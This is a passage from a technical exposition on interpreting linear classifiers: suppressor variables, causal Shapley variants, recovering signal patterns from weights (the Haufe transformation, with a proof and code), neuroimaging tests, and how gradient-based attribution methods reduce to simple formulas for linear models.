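The claim is strongest for discovery and weakest for checking models. Suppose that after training, someone shields channel 1 from the disturbance, so that x₁ = y. The score becomes y + x₂, which is 0 in half of the cases, and the classifier can no longer decide those cases. An engineer who wants to know what could break the model needs to know about channel 2, even though it has no relation to the label. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge such needs. They mention a developer who needs a list of the features the model uses in order to remove the others, and they accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about what people mean when they ask which features are important.

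### Two inputs that matter only together

The association property also has a problem unrelated to suppressors. For example, a hallway light may be on exactly when its two switches are in the same position. If x₁ and x₂ are the switch positions (+1 for up, −1 for down) and y is the state of the light (+1 for on, −1 for off), then y = x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | y = x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
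| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the light is on half of the time for each position of either switch. Each switch on its own is therefore independent of the light, so a method with the association property may mark neither. Yet the two switches together determine the light, and flipping either one always changes it. The signal direction fails here as well, because both classes have their mean at (0, 0) and the difference of means is zero.

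Martin and Haufe use a product of two inputs to show that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their example does not quite work because its inputs are 0 and 1. A 0 in either input makes the product 0, so each input is associated with the label on its own. This association disappears if the inputs are −1 and +1 instead.

This balance holds only when switch 2 is up exactly half the time. If switch 2 is up 60% of the time, the light is on 60% of the time when switch 1 is up and 40% of the time when it is down. The association property then allows a method to mark switch 1. But the association is weak, while flipping the switch has as strong an effect as before, so association is a poor measure of how much the switch matters. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time, and they leave interactions between features to later work.

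A suppressor, too, is informative only in combination with another input, and it and one of these switches may be impossible to tell apart from the data alone. Suppose channel 1 of a sensor carries the label, but its wires may be reversed, and channel 2 records whether they are right (+1) or reversed (−1). Then x₁ = y·x₂, which produces the same four rows as the hallway light. However, both inputs control the label in the hallway, while in the sensor the label appears only in channel 1 and channel 2 just helps with reading it.

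### Adding causal context

Martin and Haufe's response is to bring in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, treats the feature under study differently from the other features, which they call its context. The importance of feature Xⱼ in the context S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where E[Y | …] is the expected label given what follows the bar. The expression do(S) means setting the context features to their values from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The cc-Shapley value averages this difference over all possible contexts, with the usual Shapley weighting.

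Cutting the context off from its causes removes the spurious association that produces suppressors. In the breakfast example, both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the glucose reading, so glucose is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Knowing a collider's value makes its causes informative about each other. With Martin and Haufe's numbers, a reading of 130 implies a 97% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrate, about 21% at 60 units and 0.2% at 90, because a large breakfast already explains the high reading. If someone forced the reading to be 130, it would no longer depend on either cause, and carbohydrates would give no information about diabetes. The cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates is therefore zero. Glucose keeps its importance and also gets credit for the improvement from knowing what the patient ate.

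The same calculation works for the examples above. Each cell gives the scores of inputs 1 and 2 for a case labeled +1.

| Case | Interventional Shapley | Observational Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = y − x₂, inputs (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and 0 |
| Hallway light, inputs (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Sensor with uncertain wiring, inputs (1, 1) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and 0 |

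Only cc-Shapley distinguishes the hallway case from the sensor case, and only because someone has supplied the causal graph. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the graph contains no open path between it and the label. They present this as the association property by assuming that a feature is independent of the label only when the graph separates the two. The assumption fails in the hallway, where each switch is independent of the light although the graph connects them. cc-Shapley still credits both switches, which is the better answer but violates the association property as literally defined.

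cc-Shapley also corrects errors that the association property would miss. In a second simulated diabetes example, the features are blood glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes in the simulation, but its ordinary Shapley value is negative because both sugar measurements are colliders. The association property does not rule out this score, since BMI is statistically associated with disease status. cc-Shapley correctly gives BMI a positive score. Martin and Haufe also tried the method on real measurements of eight proteins, where it brought the scores closer to each protein's own relation to the target. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the correct scores are not independently known.

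Other causal versions of Shapley values give different results because they measure different effects. One of them, do-Shapley, measures how the label changes when every feature, including the one under study, is set from outside. Martin and Haufe calculate that glucose and carbohydrates both get zero, which is correct, since neither causes diabetes in the example. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, also applies interventions to the features but measures the effect on the model's output, and carbohydrates get a negative score again. For two correlated features in a linear model, Heskes and colleagues find that causal Shapley values equal the interventional values if a common cause produces the correlation, and the observational values if the features influence each other. The observational values are the same in both cases because they depend only on the data.

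In practice, cc-Shapley works only for small problems whose causes are well understood. It needs a causal graph that includes every common cause, and researchers usually have to draw this graph from expert knowledge. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models. The method cannot yet handle images, because a given pixel does not represent the same thing in every picture. The scores also do not add up to the prediction, as the first row of the table shows. Most importantly, cc-Shapley describes the relation between the features and the label, not a particular trained classifier, so it cannot reveal that a classifier has learned something wrong.

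### What the two directions say about causes

The signal direction and the weights support some causal conclusions even without a full causal graph, especially when both are available. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which ones in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They call a feature relevant in encoding if it depends on the label, and relevant in decoding if removing it would raise the lowest achievable error. When the noise is Gaussian with the same covariance in both classes, a feature is relevant in encoding if its entry in the signal direction is nonzero, and relevant in decoding if its weight is nonzero.

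The conclusions depend on whether the label comes before or after the measurements. In a stimulus-based experiment, the experimenter presents the label, such as a sound, and the brain activity follows. In a response-based experiment, the label is something the person does after the brain activity, such as moving the left or right hand.

| Signal entry | Weight | Label is a stimulus | Label is a response |
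|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | Nonzero | Effect of the stimulus | Cause of the response, or shares a cause with it |
| Nonzero | Zero | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Zero | Nonzero | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| Zero | Zero | Not an effect and no context | Not a cause and no context |

The signal direction alone identifies effects only in the stimulus column. The experimenter can choose the stimulus at random, so brain activity cannot have caused it, and nothing else can have caused both. In the response column, a nonzero signal entry could mean either that the activity produced the movement or that both had a hidden common cause. The weights alone don't establish causal relationships in either column, because suppressors have nonzero weights and some channels with signal have zero weights.

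Comparing the two directions can show how a channel responds to the stimulus. If it has signal but no weight, it responds only through other measured channels. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to brain recordings from 18 people who were told to rest or plan a reaching movement. They found evidence that rhythms of 8–14 Hz over sensorimotor or visual areas responded directly to the instruction, while the precuneus and anterior cingulate, two regions involved in higher functions, responded only through other areas. They also object to calling suppressors, which have weight but no signal, "confounds", as some neuroscientists do. They argue that such a channel provides "brain state context" and can itself be evidence about how brain processes influence each other.

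These rules require enough data to detect every dependence. They also require faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. The thermostat violates faithfulness because the heater cancels the weather's effect on the room's temperature. The hallway light violates it too, and the rules would lead someone to conclude that neither switch affects the light.

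### Matching the direction to the purpose

The weights are the right starting point for someone who wants to save money by removing a sensor. If the best classifier gives the sensor a weight of zero, removing it does not reduce accuracy, however much signal it contains. If the weight is nonzero, its size alone does not determine how much accuracy would fall, because the weight depends on the sensor's units. With Gaussian noise, removing sensor i and refitting the remaining weights reduces the squared distance between a class mean and the cut-off, in noise standard deviations, by wᵢ²/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where w = Σ⁻¹a. In the earlier worked example, removing channel 2 lowers the squared distance from 5.36 to 2.21, so accuracy drops from 99.0% to 93.1%.

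The weights also show how sensitive the output is to tampering with the input values. If an attacker instead tampers with the source of a measurement, such as the disturbance behind channel 2, predicting the result requires knowing both the weights and how that source affects every input.

A shortcut is a feature, like the watermark, that is related to the label in the training data but won't be when the model is used. To find one, an engineer needs to know that the feature is related to the label, which the signal direction shows, and that the model responds to it, which the weights show. Neither shows whether the relation will last, which is a causal question.

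Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give a protected attribute, such as sex or race, a nonzero weight to remove its influence. Suppose a test understates one group's ability, so the score is ability minus a group effect. The best model adds the group effect back, which makes its output independent of group. Deleting the attribute would leave only the biased test score, and the output would then differ between groups.

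The observational version can also give importance to an input the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out BMI. The observational version still gave BMI some importance because it is correlated with the other inputs, while the interventional version gave it none. They note that a model can similarly depend, through correlated inputs, on a sensitive attribute that its developers deliberately excluded. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions controversial, and compares them in an audit of models trained on US census data.

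An auditor therefore has to decide whether the rule forbids using the attribute or forbids outputs that differ between groups. To check for differing outputs, the auditor can compute the signal direction with the model's output in place of the label, and include the attribute among the measurements even if the model never receives it.

| Purpose | Question | Direction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a sensor | How much accuracy would the classifier lose? | Weights, together with the noise covariance |
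| Sensitivity to tampering | How far can an edit to this input move the output? | Weights |
| Detecting shortcuts | Does the model respond to a feature whose relation to the label will not last? | Both, plus causal knowledge |
| Scientific localization | Where does the label show up in the data? | Signal direction |
| Protected attributes: ban on use | Does the model compute with the attribute? | Weights |
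| Protected attributes: ban on unequal outputs | Do the outputs differ between groups? | Signal direction of the model's output |

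## Computing the signal direction from a trained linear classifier

The signal direction depends on the data as well as the trained classifier's weights. Haufe and colleagues show how to recover it by running the classifier on the data and measuring how each input varies with the classifier's output.

### The procedure

1. Train the classifier.
2. Compute its output ŷ = w·x for every case. This should be the raw score, because the proof below needs an output that is linear in the inputs, and a probability or a predicted class is not.
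3. Compute the covariance of each input with the output, and divide it by the variance of the output.

The result, written â and called the recovered pattern below, has one entry per input. Each entry is the average change in that input when the output rises by 1. Many papers call the procedure the Haufe transformation.

In the two-sensor example, the output x₁ − x₂ equals the label in all four rows. Channel 1 therefore has covariance 1 with the output, channel 2 has covariance 0, and the output has variance 1. The recovered pattern is (1, 0), which is the signal direction, even though the weights are (1, −1).

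Suppose a matrix Xc holds the inputs, with one row per case and the average of each column already subtracted. In Python, steps 2 and 3 are then two lines:

```
output = Xc @ w
a_hat = Xc.T @ output / (output @ output)
```

*Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial for brain researchers, instead multiplies the covariance matrix of the data by the weights. The two lines above give the same direction without building that matrix, which has ten billion entries for 100,000 inputs.

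### The theorem and its proof

The proof starts from a forward model with the classifier's output in place of the label:

x = â ŷ + e.

The residual e is whatever remains of the data after subtracting âŷ. The one requirement is that the residual is uncorrelated with the output, so that everything in the data that rises and falls linearly with the output is in the first term. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŷ gives, for input j,

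Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) = âⱼ Var(ŷ) + Cov(eⱼ, ŷ) = âⱼ Var(ŷ).

So âⱼ must be Cov(xⱼ, ŷ)/Var(ŷ). The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) is the sum of Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)wₖ over all inputs k. This sum is entry j of Cw, where C is the total covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore â = Cw/Var(ŷ).

Haufe and colleagues state the result for a model with several outputs. If W has one column of weights per output, and C_ŷ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, then

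A = C W C_ŷ⁻¹,

and each column of A is the pattern of one output. The last factor matters when the outputs are correlated. Suppose two outputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, and a channel contains only the second. Its covariances with the outputs are 0.5 and 1, which would suggest that it contains some of the first output too. Multiplying by the inverse matrix corrects them to 0 and 1. The inverse exists only if no output is a linear combination of the others, so if three class scores always sum to zero, one of them has to go.

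Inverting the weights directly gives the patterns when there are as many independent outputs as inputs, because A is then the inverse of W transposed. With fewer outputs, the usual substitute for an inverse is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, but Haufe and colleagues warn that it does not give the patterns. For a classifier with one output, the pseudoinverse is w divided by its squared length, which leaves the direction of the weights unchanged.

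The proof also implies that w·â = 1 and that the residual always has a score of zero. In the two-sensor example, subtracting (1, 0) times the output from the data leaves (x₂, x₂), the heartbeat along (1, 1), which does not affect the output.

### When the recovered pattern is the signal direction

The theorem holds for every linear classifier, including a bad one. It gives the direction in which the data move with the classifier's output, which need not be the direction in which they move with the label. To compare the two, take the forward model x = a y + noise, with equally common labels and within-class covariance Σ. The total covariance matrix is then Σ plus the variance that the signal adds, and

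Cw = (w·a) a + Σw.

The first term always points along the signal. The second is the covariance of each input with the noise that remains in the output. It doesn't change the direction of the sum if it is zero, as with the two sensors, where the classifier cancels the heartbeat completely, or if it also points along the signal. With the best weights, it points along the signal because they are proportional to Σ⁻¹a, and multiplying Σ⁻¹a by Σ gives a.

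The earlier example with Gaussian noise shows the second case. The signal is (1.5, 0) and the best weights are (1, 2). Adding 1.5² = 2.25 to the first entry of Σ gives the total covariance matrix:

| Total covariance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.27 | −0.30 |
| x₂ | −0.30 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the data covariance matrix by the weight vector (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for channel 2. The signal contributes 2.25 of the 2.67, and the remaining noise contributes 0.42. Dividing by the output variance, which is also 2.67, gives the recovered pattern (1, 0), where channel 2 is zero even though its weight is twice that of channel 1.

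A common mistake is to multiply the weights by the within-class covariance matrix. This leaves out the first term, the only one guaranteed to point along the signal. With the two sensors, all four entries of the within-class matrix are 4, so multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), which has no direction. In the Gaussian example the mistake goes unnoticed because the result, (0.42, 0), has the right direction. The mistake is easy to make because scikit-learn's LDA class stores the within-class matrix, and Haufe and colleagues use the same symbol for both matrices in their appendix on LDA.

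The mistake matters more when the weights are not the best ones. The ridge-penalized weights from the Gaussian example give these patterns:

| Penalty k | Weights | Recovered pattern, with â₁ set to 1 | Angle, pattern to signal | Same angle with the within-class matrix by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0° |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.05) | 3° | 12° |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | (1, −0.08) | 5° | 15° |
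| Very large | (1, 0) in the limit | (1, −0.09) | 5° | 16° |

A larger penalty turns the weights towards the signal but turns the recovered pattern slightly away from it. The penalized classifier cancels less noise, so its output contains more of the noise that channels 1 and 2 share, which gives channel 2 a small negative entry in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues describe the limit for a very large penalty as the difference of means "smoothed" by the data covariance.

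### The same answer without a classifier

For least-squares regression, the recovered pattern can be computed from the inputs and labels without training a classifier. The least-squares errors y − ŷ are uncorrelated with every input, because otherwise changing some weight would reduce the squared error. Each input therefore has the same covariance with the output ŷ as with the label y, so the recovered pattern is proportional to Cov(x, y). This holds exactly on the training data, however well or badly the model fits.

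With labels +1 and −1, and a fraction p of positive cases, Cov(x, y) equals 2p(1 − p) times the difference of means. Unpenalized LDA gives weights in the same direction as least squares, so its recovered pattern also points along the difference of means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) concludes that the transformation completely removes the influence of suppressors for unpenalized LDA. With a finite sample, the suppressor's entry in the pattern is only close to zero, because the two class averages of an unrelated input always differ a little by chance.

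Haufe and colleagues note that transforming the weights of least squares or LDA adds no information beyond comparing each channel with the label separately. Someone who has the labels and wants only the difference of means can subtract one class average from the other.

A classifier can still help in some situations, such as when the quantity of interest is unknown for each example. This happens with methods that separate a recording into components without labels. The inputs can then be compared only with the output.

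A signal direction computed from a trained classifier may also be more stable. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (2023) reports how well feature importances from two halves of the participants agree, for models that predict behavioural measures from brain connectivity. With 2,600 participants, the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) of the recovered patterns averaged 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The patterns were much more reliable than either the regression weights or the plain correlations between each connection and the behaviour.

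A plausible reason is that test scores contain measurement error unrelated to the brain, while predictions made from brain data contain less of it. The gain probably comes from penalties on the weights; it can't come from least squares alone, because the patterns least squares produces match the covariances with the label. But a large penalty also turns the pattern towards the directions in which the data vary most, and those are similar in both halves whatever the label is. Agreement between halves is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a known signal.

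### Covariance with the output and covariance with the label

The remaining reason to use the classifier's output instead of the label is to describe a particular classifier. If a penalized or badly trained classifier follows only part of the signal, or follows noise, the data's covariance with its output reflects this, but the covariance with the label does not. The two covariances also differ when a trained classifier is applied to new data where the noise has changed. They agree when the classifier is close to the best linear one for the data.

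The computed signal direction does not reliably show which inputs a model uses. In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) trained two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people. They forced one model's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other's to zero outside one hemisphere. Both models still predicted age well, with average errors within 6% of an unrestricted model's. The signal directions computed from the two models looked very similar and included areas where the models' weights were zero.

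A channel with zero weight can still have a large entry in the recovered pattern, because the pattern depends on the weights only through the classifier's outputs. For example, suppose two channels each contain the label plus independent noise of variance 0.1, and a classifier uses only the first. The covariance between the channels is 1 and the variance of the output is 1.1, so the recovered pattern is (1, 0.91), although the weights are (1, 0).

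Mauri and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the transformation to explain how a classifier makes its predictions, and for that purpose they are right. The second channel does vary with the output, so the pattern describes the data correctly, but only the weights show that the classifier ignores that channel. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) makes the related objection that a classifier may put a very high weight on the one sensor and moment where the classes are easiest to tell apart, and that multiplying by the covariance matrix spreads this weight over all sensors and times. That information is also in the weights, so a report on a classifier should show both the weights and the pattern.

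A recovered pattern also doesn't predict the effect of changing an input. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) uses patterns to interpret a model of bone strength and states that a pattern is neither a causal effect nor a derivative of strength with respect to the bone's geometry.

### Practical choices

Studies differ in which data they use to compute the pattern. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* computes the covariances on each training set and averages the results over 40 splits of the data. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* pools the predictions from five held-out test sets and reports correlations. If a classifier has memorized the training labels, its outputs on the training data are close to those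 labels, so the pattern is close to the plain covariance with the label and does not show the overfitting. Held-out predictions avoid this problem, but pooling them mixes the outputs of five classifiers, which may have different scales and offsets.

Averaging patterns is safer than averaging weights. Haufe and colleagues often find that weights differ considerably between datasets from the same person in the same session, because the weights change whenever the noise does. They find that the patterns remain fairly stable. Before averaging, the bone-strength study scales each pattern to length 1 so that no single fit dominates.

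If the classifier was trained on standardized inputs, converting both vectors to the original units requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its input and multiplying the corresponding pattern entry by the same number. In the Gaussian example, the standardized weights are (1.81, 0.77) and the standard deviations are 1.81 and 0.39, so dividing gives back (1, 2). Multiplying the weights instead would give (3.27, 0.30) and make channel 2 look almost irrelevant.

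Example code can undo the scaling incorrectly. Debian's *linear_model_patterns.py*, a script for the brain-recording package MNE-Python, applies the scaler's inverse_transform function to both the weights and the pattern. In scikit-learn, this function multiplies by the standard deviation and then adds the average of the input. Multiplying is correct for the pattern but not for the weights, and adding the average is wrong for both unless the average is zero. According to MNE's documentation, get_coef typically returns the weights, under the name "filters_", so a user who wants the pattern has to request "patterns_".

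### Tests on simulated and recorded brain activity

Haufe and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with a known signal. They arranged 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid and placed the signal in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. A distractor overlapped the signal in the upper left corner and also occupied the upper right. Each recording consisted of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise, whose covariance matrix they drew at random for each dataset. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples and trained three versions of logistic regression on each. The table gives the average correlation of each result with the true signal pattern, where 1 is a perfect match.

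| Result | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 (lasso) penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 (ridge) penalty | 0.76 |
| Recovered patterns, all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |

All three classifiers put large weights on the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor. These weights hardly changed between datasets, so a statistical test would have found them significantly different from zero. A significance test on weights therefore does not rule out suppressors, because a suppressor's weight is in fact nonzero.

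The plain covariance with the label and the recovered patterns did not differ significantly in performance. The simulation supports using patterns instead of weights, but it gives no reason to train a classifier just to locate a signal when the labels are known. The simulated data follow the linear forward model exactly, so the results show how well the procedure works when its assumptions hold.

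The correlation with the label did worse because it divides each covariance by the channel's standard deviation. The distractor makes that standard deviation large in the upper left corner, so the correlation there is low even though the signal is as strong as in the lower left.

They also tried a sparse version of the patterns. Each pattern entry is the slope of a regression of one input on the output, so one can add a lasso penalty to that regression. With a single output, the penalty moves every entry towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero, which suits a signal confined to few channels. The sparse patterns were slightly less accurate with 1,000 samples and slightly more accurate with fewer.

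Nobody knows the true pattern for real recordings, but a computed pattern can be checked against physics. Electrical activity at one place in the brain spreads through the head and produces a smooth, predictable map on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues recorded five minutes of EEG from 59 scalp electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes, and extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz). They then found the single electrical source, or dipole, that best explained each map. The pattern maps correlated with the potentials of their best dipoles at 0.96 to 0.98, and the weight maps at only 0.27 to 0.56.

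The dipoles for the patterns were in central and occipital areas, where earlier research places these rhythms. The dipoles for the weights were all at the surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had not been restricted to the brain. This is good evidence that patterns correspond to physical sources and weights do not, although it comes from one person and from a method that separates components without labels, not from a classifier.

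The weights and patterns differed less in a third test, which used brain scans and electrode recordings from a macaque. The weights were already largest near the electrode and at a delay of about 5 seconds, as expected from the slow response of blood flow to neural activity. The patterns were smoother and also showed the later dip in that response, at about 15 seconds.

### Where the procedure fails

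A classifier that has not found the signal gives a misleading pattern. Suppose a classifier in the Gaussian example reads only channel 2, so w = (0, 1) and its accuracy is 50%. The first term of Cw is zero, and the recovered pattern is (−2, 1), the direction in which channel 1's noise moves with channel 2. The larger entry is on channel 1, which carries the signal, but it has the wrong sign. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest using held-out accuracy to decide whether to interpret the pattern.

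Low accuracy is a warning sign, but the recovered pattern can still be correct. If the signal in the Gaussian example were ten times weaker, the best classifier would be right only 59% of the time, but its weights would still be proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern would still point along (1, 0). Errors in the weights do shift the pattern more when the signal is weaker. With weights of (1, 1), the pattern is 3 degrees off for the original signal and 11 degrees off for the weaker one, because the signal term no longer outweighs the noise.

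The same reasoning applies to classifiers that ignore correlations between inputs, such as Gaussian naive Bayes. Strictly, the theorem covers any linear classifier, although according to the 2016 tutorial the transformation applies only to those that take these correlations into account. A classifier that ignores them leaves more noise in its output. In the Gaussian example, naive Bayes would use only channel 1 and give the pattern (1, −0.09), shown in the last row of the penalty table.

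A better classifier does not solve the problem of correlated sources. If an experimenter shows faces and houses, and the faces are also brighter, the pattern will include channels that respond only to brightness. Haufe and colleagues do not count these channels as false results, because they do depend on the label. But the pattern can't separate the response to brightness from the response to faces, and no analysis of the same data can show whether the brain naturally activates the two together or the design of the experiment linked them.

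Large artefacts are a third difficulty, because covariance grows with the size of a channel's fluctuations. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and another picks up eye blinks and has a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation of 0.05. The covariances are 0.8 and 2.5, so the blink channel has the larger entry, even though a correlation of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with 400 cases. Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at correlations here, although correlations did worse in their simulation. Showing both the covariance map and the correlation map is safer, since a channel with a large covariance and a tiny correlation is probably an artefact.

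A zero in the pattern means only that an input has no linear relation to the output. Weichwald and colleagues point out that this implies independence in general only if all the variables are jointly Gaussian. The hallway light, for example, depends on an interaction between its two switches, yet the pattern is zero for both.

### How often raw weights mislead

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the examples of Haufe and colleagues are special cases with weak signals, and that weights are more reliable in practice than these examples suggest. To combine real noise with a known signal, they recorded resting activity from electrodes implanted in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, kept 38 good channels, and divided the recording into trials of two imaginary conditions. They then added an artificial signal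 to the trials of one condition, varying its strength and the number of channels that received it.

They trained a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL), which groups the inputs by channel and can drop whole channels. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the weights and the true signal, averaged over all combinations of signal strength and number of channels.

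| Classifier | Each channel and time point separately | Averaged within each channel |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| MKL | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Both classifiers ranked some channels without signal highly, mainly when the signal was weak. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong, and in most cases they were unlikely to be among the ten highest-ranked channels. Testing each channel separately, the usual alternative to a classifier, produced false positives when the signal was strong.

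The theory does not rule this out, but it gives reason for caution about the explanation. A stronger signal does not change the direction of the best weight vector, so it should not remove a suppressor. These classifiers were probably far from the best weights, because each had about 38,000 inputs and only 116 trials. Among weight vectors that separate the training cases, an SVM favors short ones, and if the signal is strong, the shortest points nearly along the signal direction.

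The result for the ten highest-ranked channels also depends on how many channels contain the signal. If only two do, any list of ten must include at least eight that do not. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this kind, typically 2% to 20% of channels respond selectively to human faces, which is at most about 8 of 38. They did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, which determines how far the weights are from the signal.

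Their results show that weights can closely resemble the signal in realistic data. However, they acknowledge that it is hard to know whether this holds for a given problem, and they recommend comparing several measures, including single-channel tests and the accuracy of both sparse and non-sparse classifiers.

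## Reading gradient-based attributions of a linear classifier

People who want to explain a single decision usually run an attribution method, which gives each input a score. Many of these methods use gradients and come from research on neural networks. They also work on a linear classifier, where each reduces to a short formula in the weights w and the inputs x.

### Methods that return the weights

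Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear score and state that the magnitude of each weight "defines the importance" of the corresponding pixel. The two-sensor example shows that this is false if importance means a relation to the label. For a deep network, they approximate the score near the given image by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient at that image, and display the absolute values of those weights. A linear classifier needs no approximation, so its map is the list of absolute weights. For the two sensors the map is (1, 1), which doesn't show that the classifier subtracts channel 2.

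Simonyan and colleagues also correctly describe the highlighted pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, but it doesn't follow that these pixels lie on the object, as they expect. They have some evidence for this from a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs. Their saliency maps led to an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although they had trained their network without object locations. The network's gradients therefore contained information about where the object was. But the procedure used the top 5% of pixels only to learn the object's colors and then filled in the rest by color, so it could tolerate some highlighted pixels outside the object.

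Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad to remove the speckle often seen in saliency maps of image networks. They found that the gradient can differ sharply between two images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, typically 50, and averages their gradients. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the average is also w. If the map looks speckled because the weights cancel a distractor, SmoothGrad doesn't remove the speckle.

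Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images makes the maps sharper. For a linear classifier, this noise changes the map only by changing the classifier, as a ridge penalty does.

DeConvNet and Guided Backprop differ from the gradient only in how they treat rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As values pass back from the output, the gradient calculation sets them to zero at every ReLU whose input was negative. DeConvNet instead sets backward values to zero when they are themselves negative, and Guided Backprop applies both rules. A linear classifier has no ReLUs, so both methods return w. This result is far from what *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives as DeConvNet's purpose, which is to reveal the stimuli that excite a given part of a network.

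### Methods that multiply the weights by the input

Gradient times input gives input i the score wᵢxᵢ, so the full list of scores is w⊙x, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe each score as an approximation of the change in the output if that input were set to zero. When the output is linear, the approximation is exact, because setting xᵢ to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output. The scores add up to the output minus the constant b, which is zero in the examples below.

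Raw weights depend on the units of the input, but the product of weight and input does not. If a sensor's readings switch from volts to millivolts, its best weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the product stays the same. However, the product depends on which input value is set to zero. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the product is zero at every pixel of the ball, so the map can never highlight it.

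Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output and passes its value back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the amount it receives among its inputs in proportion to the terms of its weighted sum. A linear classifier has only one such step, in which input i receives

(wᵢxᵢ / Σₖ wₖxₖ) × f(x) = wᵢxᵢ.

The basic LRP rule, called LRP-0 in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), also gives gradient times input. With a hidden layer, each hidden neuron's value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving the input times the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for networks built from ReLUs and max-pooling, as long as the constants count as inputs. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*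 (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) proves the same result. The other LRP rules are more or less all based on LRP-0, according to the innsight paper.

Deep Taylor decomposition generalizes LRP. For each neuron it chooses a root point x₀, a point where the weighted sum is zero, and gives input i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ). Choosing the origin as the root point gives w⊙x, and papers call this choice the z-rule. The w²-rule chooses the root point closest to x instead. The shortest path from x to the points with a zero score runs along w, so x − x₀ is w times f(x)/(w·w), and input i gets

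(wᵢ² / w·w) × f(x).

The w²-rule therefore divides the output in the same proportions for every input. In the Gaussian example with weights (1, 2), the channel without signal gets 80% of the output.

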